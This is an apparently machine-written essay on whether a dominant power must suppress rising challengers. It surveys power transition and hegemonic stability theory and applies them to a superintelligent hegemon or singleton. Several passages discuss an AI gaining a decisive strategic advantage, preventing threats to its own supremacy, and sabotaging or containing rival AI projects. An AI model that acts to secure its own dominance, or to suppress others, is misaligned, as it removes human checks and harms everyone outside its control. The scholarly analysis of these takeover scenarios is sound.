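# Must a dominant power suppress rising challengers? Evidence from international relations and its bearing on superintelligence

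## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

International relations is the study of how states deal with one another, and one of its oldest problems is how the strongest state in a region or in the world should respond to a rising rival. Scholars call the strongest state a hegemon, or dominant power, meaning the actor strong enough to set and uphold the main rules of an international order. When another state grows faster, the gap between them narrows. The hegemon can attack while it is still ahead, try to slow its rival by milder means, offer the rival a better deal, reform itself to grow faster, or do nothing. Scholars disagree about which of these responses keeps a hegemon safe, and in particular about whether letting the rival grow at all is too dangerous.

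The same problem arises in the debate about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans. Whoever directed the first one might hold a larger lead than any state ever has, and would then have to decide what to do about everyone else who wanted such a system.

### Sparta's debate about Athens

The best-known example is Sparta's response to the rise of Athens. In 432 BC Sparta led an alliance of Greek cities and was the strongest power on land. Athens had fought beside Sparta against the Persian invasion half a century earlier and had since built a naval empire of tribute-paying allies. Corinth and other cities in the Spartan alliance complained to Sparta about Athenian encroachments, and the Spartans debated what to do. Thucydides, an Athenian general who wrote the history of the war that followed, reconstructed the speeches, which covered most of the policies that scholars still discuss.

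Sthenelaidas, one of Sparta's leading magistrates, wanted war at once. He argued that Athens had wronged Sparta's allies and that Sparta must not let it grow any further. The Corinthians also wanted war, and threatened that Sparta's allies might look for another protector if it kept delaying. King Archidamus preferred to wait. Sparta had the better infantry, but Athens had more ships and far more money, and burning the fields around Athens would settle little while the Athenians could import what they needed by sea. He also thought Sparta would gain more by threatening the farmland than by destroying it. He proposed sending envoys to protest without threatening war or hinting at submission, while Sparta spent two or three years finding new allies, Greek or foreign, and building up its own resources. Athenian envoys who happened to be in Sparta offered arbitration under the existing treaty.

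According to Thucydides, Sparta stayed inactive for most of the fifty years in which Athens rose, partly because of wars at home. Its assembly then decided that Athens had broken the treaty and that war must follow. Thucydides attributed this decision more to Spartan fear of Athens's growing power than to the allies' arguments.

### Hegemons, challengers and the policies open to them

*War and Change in World Politics* (Gilpin, 1981) distinguishes a hegemonic system, in which one powerful state dominates the lesser ones, from a bipolar system with two leading states and a balance of power among three or more. Gilpin meant dominance in a relative sense. He argued that no state has ever completely controlled an international system, and that change happens because economic, political and technological forces escape the dominant states' control.

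A challenger is a rising actor that could come to rival the dominant power, whether or not it wants to change the order. A state's intentions depend partly on what scholars call satisfaction, the degree to which it accepts the order's rules and its own share of the benefits.

Preponderance means that one actor has a large power advantage over every other, and parity means that the dominant power and a challenger are roughly equal. A power transition is the shift from preponderance towards parity, and it sometimes continues until the challenger overtakes the dominant power. Sparta was already close to parity with Athens in 432 BC, because most of Greece was subject to Athens, so Sparta's behavior is a poor guide to how a hegemon acts when its lead is still enormous.

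Power also has several components, as Archidamus' comparison of infantry, ships and money shows, and a state can be preponderant in one but not the others. In 1907, while Germany was building a battle fleet, the British Foreign Office official Crowe wrote a memorandum, *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England*, that tied Britain's survival as an independent country to preponderance at sea. States can also fear different parts of the same rival's power. According to *Preventive War*, by the political scientist Jack Levy, France in the mid-1930s most feared the growth of the German army, while Britain worried about German air power.

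Gilpin divided a challenged hegemon's policies into those that raise more resources and those that cut the cost of its position. It can raise resources by taxing its citizens, exacting tribute from other states or, best of all in his view, reforming its economy and institutions so that they produce more. His ways to cut costs were war against the challenger, expansion to a frontier that is cheaper to defend, and retrenchment, which is a deliberate cut in foreign commitments. He considered concessions to the rising power the most difficult form of retrenchment.

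Accommodation means conceding status, influence or resources to a rising power so that it has less reason to fight. It is clearer to treat this separately from withdrawal, because a hegemon may abandon a distant base and offer its rival nothing, or it may give the rival a larger say in common institutions without withdrawing from anywhere. The older word for accommodation is appeasement. Gilpin regretted that the word had been in disrepute since the Munich conference of 1938, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia.

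Containment means limiting a rival's growth or reach through alliances, trade restrictions, technology denial or threats, short of war. Suppression means any policy, from technology denial to war, that is meant to stop a challenger from growing strong. An alliance that keeps a rival from invading its neighbours but leaves its economy free to grow is containment but not suppression. A ban on selling the rival advanced machinery is both if its purpose is to hold back the rival's growth.

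Preventive war is the violent extreme of suppression, in which a state starts a war now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. Levy distinguishes it from preemptive war, which a state starts because it believes an attack is imminent. The preempting state does not want war but hopes to gain by moving first, whereas a state with a preventive motive wants war in the short term because it expects worse conditions later. A shift in power can create this motive if it takes the rival across an important threshold, even if the rival is not on course to overtake the state. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 although Iraq had no prospect of becoming a hegemon.

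Scholars define preventive war differently. Levy confines the term to military responses to an adverse shift in military power, which excludes covert action, arms build-ups, new alliances and economic revival even when they serve the same end. He discusses the view of the historian Paul Schroeder, who also includes wars that a state fights to rescue a threatened international order. This wider definition has some appeal for studying hegemons, because they uphold the order, but it makes it hard to tell whether fear of a rising rival caused a particular war. Levy knew of no war that the preventive motive alone would have been enough to cause, and he prefers to treat prevention as a strategy that can contribute to a war alongside other causes.

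### Why the question arises for superintelligence

A superintelligent hegemon is a dominant actor whose position rests on AI far more capable than humans. The actor may be the AI itself or the people who direct it. The concept of a singleton makes the comparison with states interesting. Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

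The concept of a singleton is broader than that of a world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom even includes a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers favour one another, in which case there is no single ruler. All of these could solve global coordination problems, for example by preventing arms races or stopping a small group from using a decisive technology to seize most of the world's resources.

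Bostrom weighed these benefits against the serious danger of losing the checks that states place on one another. If a state stagnates or adopts ruinous policies, others may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and better-run societies may serve as models for reform. These corrections disappear when the whole world has a single decision-maker at the top. Rising challengers can therefore be a safeguard as well as a threat, and a hegemon that suppresses all of them removes that safeguard.

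A technological breakthrough could lead to a singleton. Bostrom wrote that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its superiority to prevent others from catching up. He later called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination (discussed in KatjaGrace's 2014 online reading-group post, *Superintelligence 7*). The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the notion is relative to circumstances, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. It also suggests that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant actor may need to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. Whether anyone could obtain such an advantage before rivals intervened is a separate question. An actor with the advantage would also not necessarily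 become a singleton, since it could decline to use it.

Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that does little more than guarantee security and a few other background conditions, and that people would hardly notice in daily life. Even this machine, which is about as mild as a hegemon can be, would have to deal with an actor who was building something strong enough to overthrow it, because an agency that cannot prevent threats to its supremacy is no longer a singleton.

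Two commenters on KatjaGrace's post discussed such a case. One asked whether people would accept a friendly AI that otherwise interfered little but made war on a secret project to build an unfriendly one. The other replied that the friendly AI would either sabotage the project or contain the AI it produced, and that a large enough head start in hardware might make containment safe even after the rival's release. This commenter thought "police action" a better term than "war", since the friendly AI could act against machines without harming people. These are arguments by anonymous commenters, not evidence, but they identify the point in dispute. The second commenter assumes that the enforcer can recognise a dangerous project and stop it easily. The example also assumes that the project is dangerous, whereas a challenger as defined above need not be hostile.

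The definition of a singleton doesn't settle how much suppression it requires. A singleton must be able to prevent threats, but it might preserve that ability by growing faster than everyone else, or by limiting others' power and leaving them free within that limit. Experience with human hegemons might help show how low the limit would have to be and whether other actors would accept it.

### What hegemons do, what works and what is necessary

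Writers on rising powers often treat three claims as one: that dominant powers do suppress challengers, that suppression works, and that a dominant power must suppress challengers to stay secure. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others. Suppression can be common but useless, as bloodletting was in medicine. It can work without being necessary, if concessions would have provided the same security with less sacrifice. It can also be necessary and still fail, in which case no policy would keep the dominant power secure.

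Thucydides' remark about Spartan fear belongs with the claim about behaviour. It explains why the assembly chose war, but not whether Sparta would have been worse off if it had followed Archidamus' advice to delay.

Whether suppression works depends on what counts as success. Levy points out that a strike may not be worth its risks if the target can rebuild within a few years. But a few years might be enough for a hegemon that needs only a short delay. Side effects count too, since a strike may frighten other potential challengers into giving up or arming themselves.

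Necessity is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires that every other available policy would have left the hegemon insecure. Crowe's memorandum shows how easy it is to overlook this requirement. Even if Crowe was right that Britain could not survive without preponderance at sea, it would not follow that Britain had to hold back the German fleet, because Britain could also have kept its lead by building more ships.

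The word "secure" is also ambiguous, since it can mean surviving or staying first. A state that loses first place but remains prosperous and unattacked, without having suppressed anyone, is secure only in the sense of surviving. Defining security as staying first makes the case for suppression look stronger from the outset. Bostrom's definition of a singleton mentions both existence and supremacy, so arguments about superintelligence can shift from one meaning to the other.

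Different kinds of evidence suit different claims. Researchers use formal models to work out mathematically what rational actors would do under stated assumptions. These models help test whether suppression is necessary, because a model in which a hegemon and a rising rival can keep a stable peace shows that it is not always required. Many of them centre on the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. Levy cautions that the models treat power as a single quantity, without distinguishing between its kinds.

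Statistical studies can provide evidence about behaviour by showing how often shifts in power precede war. They measure gradual changes in armies, economies and populations well, but sudden jumps badly. Levy mentions Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and the Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1955, which both alarmed a rival but did not show up in the standard indicators of national power. This weakness matters here because a breakthrough in AI could be a similar jump.

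Historical comparisons can show what leaders feared and which alternatives they considered. But most case studies of preventive war focus on the declining state, and Levy complains that they neglect what the rising state believed and did. Gilpin presented his own ideas as a plausible account drawn from historical experience, not as hypotheses he had tested.

Attempts to deny a rival a decisive technology give the most direct evidence on whether suppression works, because historians often know when the rival acquired the technology anyway. They still have to estimate when the rival would have acquired it without interference. In laboratory experiments, researchers can isolate a cause by randomly assigning people to different situations, but the participants risk small sums of money rather than their country.

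There are few historical cases to draw on. Dong Sun Lee's book-length study covers fourteen power shifts among great powers over two centuries. Reclassifying one of them changes any percentage calculated from the set by about seven points, and scholars disagree about how to classify cases such as Germany in 1914. The cases also aren't independent, because leaders remember the previous war when they decide about the next. There are no cases of a superintelligent hegemon. If Gilpin is right that no state has ever completely controlled an international system, every historical hegemon was much weaker than a singleton and had to deal with rivals it could not simply disable.

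## How power transition theory explains wars with challengers

Power transition theory is the best-known account of why dominant powers and rising challengers go to war. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed it in *World Politics* (1958), and Jacek Kugler, Douglas Lemke and others later developed it. The theory holds that a large lead keeps the peace, which gives the dominant power a reason to preserve its lead. But it also holds that a challenger's strength comes mostly from its own economic development, which outsiders find hard to stop.

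### How a challenger catches up

Organski pictured the world's states as a pyramid, with one dominant power at the top, then a few great powers, more middle powers and many small ones. The rules of the international order benefit the dominant power and its allies most. Organski thought the ranking of states mattered more than anarchy, the absence of any authority above states to protect them. Anarchy is the usual starting point for realists, who explain world politics mainly by states' pursuit of power and security.

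States climb the pyramid mainly by developing at home. In this theory, a country's power depends on the size of its population, how productive its people are, and how well its government can draw on their output for national purposes. Population usually changes slowly, while a government's control over resources can change fast. Organski saw industrialisation as the main source of shifts in power. A large agricultural country has only potential power. Its power grows rapidly while it industrialises, then more slowly once its economy matures. Because countries industrialise at different times, a populous latecomer can overtake a smaller country that started first. Organski foresaw China's rise in 1958, though he was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States, as Kim and Gates point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* (2015).

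In power transition theory, a challenger needs both an opportunity and a motive to go to war. Parity with the dominant power provides the opportunity, and according to Organski, dissatisfaction with the existing order provides the motive. A state that was weak when others wrote the rules may later find that it gets less from them than it is now strong enough to demand, and it may want to reform or replace the order. The dominant power rarely gives up its own order voluntarily, so the dissatisfied state turns to force once it has a fair chance of winning. A satisfied state can overtake the dominant power peacefully.

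### Parity between states and balance between alliances

Balance-of-power theorists expect nearly the opposite. They think states keep the peace by matching one another's strength, through armaments or alliances, so that none can expect an easy victory. They fear preponderance because a state without an equal can attack others at little risk. Organski replied that a much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting, and that a much weaker one would be foolish to resist by force. In his view, war becomes attractive when both sides can reasonably hope to win. His argument is about how often wars happen, though, and we can infer little from it about whether the weaker side likes the peace, which under preponderance may hold because that side gives way.

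The two theories clash less often than this suggests, because one concerns parity between individual states and the other concerns balance between whole alliances. Rauch (2018), in *Realism and Power Transition Theory*, reports that researchers usually place two states at parity when one has between 80 and 120 per cent of the other's power. He describes four combinations of parity and balance. The table illustrates them with invented numbers for each state's power and ignores differences in satisfaction.

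| The two alliances | Parity at the top? | Alliances balanced? | Power transition theorists expect | Balance-of-power theorists expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 100 against 100 + 100 | Yes | Yes | Conflict | Peace |
| 100 + 20 against 40 + 40 + 40 | No | Yes | Peace | Peace |
| 100 + 100 against 100 + 100 + 100 | Yes | No | Conflict | Conflict |
| 100 + 60 against 30 + 30 + 30 | No | No | Peace | Conflict |

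Rauch thought the United States roughly fit the bottom row in 2015. Its economy was nearly as large as the next three combined, and two of those, Japan and Germany, were its allies. If China kept growing, it might reach parity with the United States while the American alliance remained stronger overall, a combination that worries both groups of theorists. A superintelligent hegemon would be an extreme case of the bottom row, where the theories disagree about whether others should feel safe.

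### Slowing a challenger or satisfying it

If preponderance brings peace, it seems to follow that a hegemon should stop any peer from emerging. Rauch accepts that the theory supports this advice up to a point, with building up the hegemon's own strength as a milder alternative. Stopping a peer is difficult because much of a country's growth comes from within. An outside power can restrict trade or sabotage a factory, but it cannot easily keep another country's people from moving into industry or its government from learning to collect taxes.

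A policy that slows a challenger's growth without stopping it also delays the dangerous period around parity but makes it longer. Suppose a challenger has 40 per cent of the hegemon's power and grows by 6 per cent a year, while the hegemon grows by 2 per cent. The challenger reaches 80 per cent of the hegemon's power after about 18 years and 120 per cent about ten and a half years later. If the hegemon cuts the challenger's growth to 5 per cent, the challenger takes about 24 years to reach 80 per cent and another 14 to reach 120 per cent. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general when growth is steady.

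Suppression may also create the motive for war, by convincing a fairly contented state that the order has no place for it. Rauch's advice therefore depends on how satisfied the rising power is. If it is extremely and incurably dissatisfied, he thinks the theory supports countermeasures much like those that balance-of-power theorists recommend. If it is only slightly dissatisfied, or not at all, the hegemon should avoid alienating it and give it a larger stake in the order. This requires the hegemon to give up some of the benefits that made the order worth upholding, but the hegemon can influence another country's satisfaction more easily than its development.

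Rauch complains that many writers drop satisfaction from the theory and keep only the part about rising powers, a version he calls "PTT light". Slogans about rising powers always provoking war have little to do with Organski's argument, and Rauch fears they could become self-fulfilling if governments act on them. The political scientist Graham Allison brought the subject to a much wider public with his Thucydides Trap, the idea that war threatens when a rising power is about to displace a ruling one. His idea owes a good deal to power transition theory.

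### Gilpin's declining hegemon

Robert Gilpin analysed the same process in terms of costs. As a rising state grows stronger, changing the order becomes easier for it, so it demands new rules, a larger sphere of influence and, above all, more territory. Meanwhile, the hegemon finds the order harder to pay for. Gilpin doubted that most of the hegemon's remedies would work for long. The French monarchy helped bring on the Revolution by trying to raise taxes to compete with Britain, and Athens's allies revolted when it demanded more tribute. Reform works better. Imperial China held off invaders for centuries because its economy and technology stayed ahead of its neighbours', whereas Rome's economy stagnated. But Gilpin thought that ageing societies seldom reform, because people defend their privileges and institutions keep to familiar methods.

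Cutting commitments is also risky. Rome brought the Goths into the empire to help defend its frontiers and taught them military techniques that they later used against it. Conceding to a rival makes a hegemon look weak, so its allies look for better deals elsewhere and other rivals press harder. Hegemons therefore tend to put off cutting commitments until a threat or defeat forces them to, and they then lose even more prestige.

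Gilpin called preventive war the most attractive response to decline because it removes the source of the problem. He also believed that statesmen who saw a choice between fighting and declining had mostly fought, though he offered no count of cases. He did not recommend the policy, and he warned that leaders soon lose control of such wars. A hegemon and a challenger can also exhaust each other and clear the way for a third power on the edge of the system. If a hegemon has several potential challengers, defeating one might leave it too weak to face the next.

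Gilpin's main example of successful retrenchment is Britain before the First World War. By the 1890s it had rivals on every continent. Proposals to pool the empire's resources or revive British industry achieved little, so the government settled its disputes one at a time. It accepted American primacy in the Caribbean, made an alliance with Japan in 1902, and reached agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. These settlements allowed Britain to concentrate on the German navy, which shows that a hegemon can accommodate some challengers in order to contain another. Britain still had to fight Germany in 1914, but with the other four as friends or allies by the end.

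### Why some realists distrust even a satisfied challenger

John Mearsheimer, a realist at the University of Chicago, leaves satisfaction out of his argument. In The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014), he starts from the fact that a state in trouble has no police to call. Other states may have dangerous weapons, and nobody can be certain what they intend. Each state is safest when it is much stronger than its neighbours, so great powers look for chances to gain power and to stop others from gaining it at their expense. Mearsheimer thinks that oceans and nationalism put domination of the whole world out of reach, and that the most a state can achieve is to dominate its own region. A state that does so then tries to stop any other state from dominating another region, because a rival with nothing to fear at home would be free to make trouble in the hegemon's region.

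Mearsheimer's evidence comes from the United States, which helped defeat all four states that tried to dominate Europe or Asia in the twentieth century: imperial Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. He adds that the United States stated its intention to remain the leading power in strategy documents of 1992 and 2002. This is good evidence that the United States opposes regional domination by others, but opposing a rival's growth is a broader policy. American troops entered the First World War only in 1917, when Germany looked as if it might win, and the United States contained the Soviet Union for decades without attacking it. Mearsheimer also regards the United States as the only regional hegemon in modern history, so his rule about how regional hegemons behave is based on a single country.

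Britain's treatment of the United States is a difficult case for his theory. Britain was the leading naval and imperial power of its time, yet it let a rising United States dominate the Western Hemisphere and gained an ally in two world wars. The case doesn't strictly break his rule, because Britain was not a regional hegemon by his definition.

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) gives fear of decline an even larger role. Copeland assumes that states are rational, care most about security and cannot know what others will want in the future. He argues that under these conditions, the state most likely to start a major war is the strongest military power once it has begun to decline. It fears what its rival might do later, when resistance would be harder, so it may start a war even if it is not greedy and the rival has done nothing hostile.

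In Copeland's theory, the number of great powers affects how strong a declining state must be before it attacks. If there are several, it may have to fight a coalition, so he expects it to attack only with a marked military advantage. If there are just two, it may attack when they are about equal, or even when it is weaker. He also expects war to become more likely when leaders believe their decline will be deep and irreversible. He therefore counts economic and potential power separately from military power. A state with the best army but a smaller economy and population than its rival can expect to lose its military lead before long. By the same reasoning, a hegemon that expects to recover, or to level off while still secure, has much less reason to attack. Gilpin's preferred remedy of reform would then reduce the pressure for war even if it never restored the hegemon's full lead.

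### Who starts the war

Organski expected the dissatisfied challenger to start the war as it approached parity. Copeland thinks this makes little sense, because a rising state could win more easily and with smaller losses if it waited. Even a state fighting for status would gain more of it later. He adds that German leaders began both world wars only after concluding that Germany was declining, and that a declining great power also brought on each of the seven major wars before 1900 that he examined.

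The case for waiting assumes that the hegemon will leave the rising state alone. If the challenger's leaders expect the hegemon to attack or restrict their growth, they may prefer to fight at parity rather than wait. A hegemon that suppresses a patient challenger because it fears a future war might therefore give that challenger a reason to start one early. Bargaining models of preventive war formalize these expectations.

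In Gilpin's account, the challenger creates the pressure for change, but either side may strike first. Copeland groups him with Organski as someone who blames the rising state, and Gilpin did write that rising states try to change the order as soon as they stand to gain more than they lose. But he also thought that Sparta started its war to crush Athens while it still could, and that a dominant power goes to war to limit its losses.

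Much of the remaining disagreement depends on how scholars classify Germany in 1914. Organski treated Britain as the dominant power and Germany as the challenger, while Copeland regards Germany as the dominant military power and argues that it feared Russia's growth. Both sides can cite the same research. Organski and Kugler found that Germany had clearly overtaken Britain by 1913, and Kugler and William Domke estimated that Germany's mobilised strength in 1914 almost equalled that of Britain, France and Russia combined. Germany's overtaking of Britain before the war was awkward for the original theory, which expected war to come before the challenger passed the dominant power. Organski and Kugler responded by comparing coalitions, and argued that Germany's side had not yet overtaken Britain's.

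If Copeland is right about 1914, Germany had the dominant army and attacked because its leaders feared decline. But Germany had not made the international order, so its attack was not a case of a hegemon suppressing a challenger to that order. Britain came closest to being such a hegemon, and it did not launch a preventive war against Germany. Copeland's "dominant" powers are therefore weak evidence of how hegemons behave, unless those powers also set the rules.

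Richard Ned Lebow doubts both explanations. He concludes from his data on wars since 1648 that rising, great and dominant powers fought far more often over their standing than over security or material gain. If so, a dominant power might cause a war by humiliating a challenger it had no need to fear.

In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) assessed power transition theory by the standards of the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos called a line of research progressive when changes to it lead to successful new predictions, and degenerating when researchers only patch it to explain away failures. DiCicco and Levy judged the theory progressive on the whole, but saw signs of degeneration in its treatment of when wars begin, who starts them and what causes them. A hegemon deciding whether to suppress a rival would most want to understand these points.

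### How to tell whether a challenger is dissatisfied

Organski could reply to Copeland that some states are too dissatisfied to wait. Copeland regards dissatisfaction as an ad hoc explanation that scholars add when power alone fails to account for a war. The explanation also risks being circular. If a historian calls Germany dissatisfied because it went to war, its dissatisfaction cannot also explain why it did.

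Rauch also argues that dissatisfaction would add nothing to what parity already explains if it followed automatically from a state's rank or strength. He therefore insists that researchers treat it as independent of power. Mearsheimer instead ties dissatisfaction to power, since he believes that great powers stay discontented until they dominate the whole system. On that assumption, a challenger cannot be satisfied, and accommodation only strengthens a future enemy.

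To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need signs of dissatisfaction that they can observe before the fighting starts, such as a state's choice of allies, its territorial claims or its conduct in international institutions. These signs can mislead, because a patient challenger has good reason to look contented until it is strong. A contented challenger may also begin to protest because the hegemon is holding it back, and the hegemon would then see the protests as proof that it had been right to worry.

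The political scientist Steve Chan, in a book reviewed in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-2* (2020), objects to the common assumption that rising powers want to overturn the international order while established powers want to keep it. A dominant power may also become dissatisfied with its own rules and use its strength to rewrite them. Scholars who measure only the challenger's satisfaction would then blame the wrong side for the conflict.

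### Regional orders and AI

Organski focused on the top of the world's pyramid. Douglas Lemke proposed that each region also has its own smaller pyramid, in which a local dominant power upholds a local order. Parity and dissatisfaction can lead to war there as they do among the great powers, as long as no great power steps in. DiCicco and Levy considered this model progressive. It gives researchers many more cases to study than the few contests for world leadership, and it suggests that a state may resent its region's arrangements while accepting those of the wider world. A hegemon could sometimes satisfy such a state with a regional concession, as Britain did when it gave way to the United States in the Caribbean.

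*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), an August preprint, extends the theory's account of growth to include AI. It argues that scholars have tended to treat AI as a separate capability or as a matter for particular sectors. Since the theory already traces power to population, economic output and political capacity, the preprint proposes studying how AI changes each of these, and so how quickly China and the United States gain or lose ground. The argument is conceptual and does not estimate the size of the effect.

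The effect could be large if AI did much of the work that now requires people. Population would no longer limit a small country's power as it did in Organski's account, and a hegemon could lose the decades of warning it had when challengers rose by industrialising. In the earlier example, the challenger has 40 per cent of the hegemon's power. If AI raised the challenger's growth to 30 per cent a year while the hegemon's stayed at 2 per cent, the challenger would enter the parity range in about three years and leave it less than two years later. If the hegemon grew faster instead, the challenger would fall further behind and the hegemon would stay preponderant without suppressing it.

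AI could also make a challenger's growth easier to stop, if that growth depended on chips or models that only a few suppliers could provide. In Organski's theory, satisfying a challenger makes sense partly because outsiders have little power over another country's development. A hegemon that could cut off the main source of a rival's growth would need the rival's goodwill less.

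## How hegemonic stability theory explains order under a dominant power

Organski and Gilpin mostly treated the international order as something a dominant power arranges for its own benefit. According to hegemonic stability theory, other states may also need that order and may be unable to maintain it without the dominant power. The theory came out of economic history, and its founder worried less about challengers than about a world without a leader.

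### What was missing in 1931

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the American economist Charles Kindleberger asked why the slump that began in 1929 was so deep and long. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008) recounts his answer that Britain was no longer strong enough to stabilise the world economy and the United States did not yet want to. He concluded that the world economy needs "a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

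Kindleberger gave the stabiliser three jobs. It should keep its market fairly open to imports, make more long-term loans abroad when business is bad, and provide emergency loans in a crisis. Nobody did these jobs reliably after 1929. The United States raised its tariffs in 1930, and more than forty countries retaliated. When a banking crisis spread from Austria to Germany and Britain in 1931, there was no international lender of last resort, an institution that keeps lending in a panic when everyone else has stopped. Kindleberger recalled in *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988) that the Bank for International Settlements was too new and too small for the task. The Bank of England said Britain was too weak to lend more to central Europe, while the United States and France thought only of their national responsibilities.

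Economists call a benefit a public good if people can enjoy it without paying for it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Kindleberger thought economic stability was a public good. If someone stops a panic in Vienna, London is safer whether or not it contributed, so each country is tempted to let others pay. A hegemon may be so large that its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost, which gives it less reason to hold back.

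Other scholars applied the same reasoning to military security. But trade and protection are imperfect examples of public goods, because a hegemon can close its market to a particular country or refuse to defend that country. The hegemon can therefore provide order for friendly states while containing a rival.

The United States still acts as the lender Kindleberger wanted. *Charles Kindleberger, the Dollar System, and Financial Crises*, a book review from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes how the American central bank responded to the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 by agreeing to lend to the central banks of the euro area, Britain and Switzerland against their own currencies.

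### Who pays for the order

In Kindleberger's benevolent version of the theory, the leader carries more than its share of the cost while others take a free ride. Gilpin and another realist, Stephen Krasner, developed a coercive version, in which the hegemon upholds the order for its own national interest and can make others contribute. It might, for instance, threaten to cut off their trade or investment, or force open a market it needs. Robert Keohane, who doubted both versions, gave the theory its name in 1980.

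Britain and the United States each combined generosity with pressure. Britain opened its market to foreign grain in 1846 but also forced India into the world economy. The United States paid for the Marshall Plan but also used its economic leverage to make Britain give up its imperial trade preferences. A rising power that free-rides on the order has little reason to overturn it, whereas one that is forced to contribute has a grievance it may act on once it is strong.

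### Krasner's test against the history of trade

Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, tested the theory on one part of the order, the openness of trade. He assumed that governments want income, growth, social stability and political power. Open trade raises incomes, but it also exposes farmers and workers to foreign competition and leaves a small country vulnerable to a large partner that threatens to stop trading. These drawbacks matter least to a large, advanced economy, because trade makes up a small part of its income and its workers can change jobs more easily. Krasner therefore expected a hegemon to favour open trade, especially while its lead was growing, and to attract other states by offering access to its market. He expected small states to join but found medium-sized ones hard to predict.

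He judged that trade was becoming more open when tariffs fell, trade grew relative to national income, and advanced countries traded less within regional blocs. He then compared these trends with the strongest state's economic lead, which he measured by income per head, total output, and shares of world trade and investment.

| Period | Strongest trading economy | Direction of trade | Does it fit? |
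|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | More open | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, starting to decline | Slightly more closed | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining further | More open | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States, rising | More closed | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States, at its peak | More open | Yes |
| 1960 to early 1970s | United States, declining | More open | No |

The theory fully explained only three of the six periods. Britain's share of world trade fell from more than twice that of its nearest rival in 1900 to 1.2 times in 1913, yet Britain kept to free trade. The United States had the strongest economy after the First World War but hardly tried to open the world's markets, and it raised its own tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930. Krasner allowed that its lead may have been too small to open those markets anyway, since its share of trade was only 26 per cent above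 the next country's.

To explain these failures, Krasner argued that governments change course only after a shock such as a war or a depression, and that earlier policies create groups with a stake in keeping them. Free trade enriched Britain's bankers and exporters, who then resisted protection. A century of tariffs had given American industries a similar stake in protection, and congressional committees were receptive to them. This amendment fits the history better but makes the theory harder to refute, because Krasner did not specify how long the delay should last. The six periods he studied also include only two hegemons.

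Cohen describes a similar result for monetary systems. The economist Barry Eichengreen studied how the gold standard, the interwar arrangements and the postwar Bretton Woods system began, operated and collapsed. He found evidence both for and against the theory. Hegemony seemed neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable monetary order.

Krasner's history also shows that a hegemon can fail to control the country that eventually replaces it. By 1860 the American economy was larger than Britain's, and Britain could neither persuade nor compel the United States to lower its tariffs. When railways brought cheap grain from the Midwest to Europe, Germany and France raised tariffs against it. Britain kept its market open and let its own farming shrink.

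### Whether several states could do the job

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) objected that both versions assume states cannot act together. Suppose a public good costs 10 and produces benefits of 30, which states receive in proportion to their size. A hegemon with half of the benefits receives 15, so it gains 5 even if it pays the full cost. If its share falls to 30 per cent, it receives only 9 and will not pay alone. Hegemonic stability theory predicts that the good will then disappear. But two states with 30 per cent each receive 18 between them. If they split the cost, each pays 5 and gains 4. Neither can leave the other to pay the full cost, because a state that paid alone would lose 1.

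Snidal thought decline might even lead to a better outcome. Suppose improving the good costs another 10 and adds 18 in benefits. A hegemon that receives half the benefits gains only 9, so it will not pay for the improvement alone. The two smaller states gain 10.8 between them, so they have reason to buy the improvement as well if they can agree. Hegemony is therefore a special case in which one state is large enough to act alone. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation need not vanish with hegemony, but found Snidal's defence of the point unsound and offered a different model.

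Agreement becomes harder as states become more numerous and more equal. With eight equal states, each receives 3.75, and any three could share the cost of the original good and still gain slightly. But each would prefer to be one of the five that pay nothing.

A single provider also has an advantage when time is short. Kindleberger complained that the International Monetary Fund made decisions slowly, whereas a lender of last resort may have to act within hours. He thought loans between central banks worked better, but that one important bank could undermine them by holding back. Governments can negotiate tariffs for years without disaster, so trade depends less on a single leader than crisis lending does.

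### Institutions and self-restraint

Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that countries could keep cooperating after their hegemon had declined. He studied international regimes, which are shared principles, rules and procedures for a subject such as trade or money. A hegemon often helps create a regime, but maintaining one is easier than starting it. Governments already know the rules and can see who breaks them, and if the regime collapsed they would have to negotiate a new one. Keohane defined cooperation as governments adjusting policies that would otherwise conflict, so it does not require their interests to coincide.

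Keohane assumed that American hegemony was already ending. The American share of world output had fallen from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter by the mid-1970s, but much of this decline came from other countries recovering from the war, and it had largely levelled off by the end of the 1980s. Keohane later conceded that the British scholar Susan Strange had been right to call the end of American hegemony a myth. The survival of the postwar trade rules is therefore weak evidence that rules can outlast a hegemon. Krasner's failure to explain the 1960s also looks less serious, since the United States was still the hegemon then, though a weaker one.

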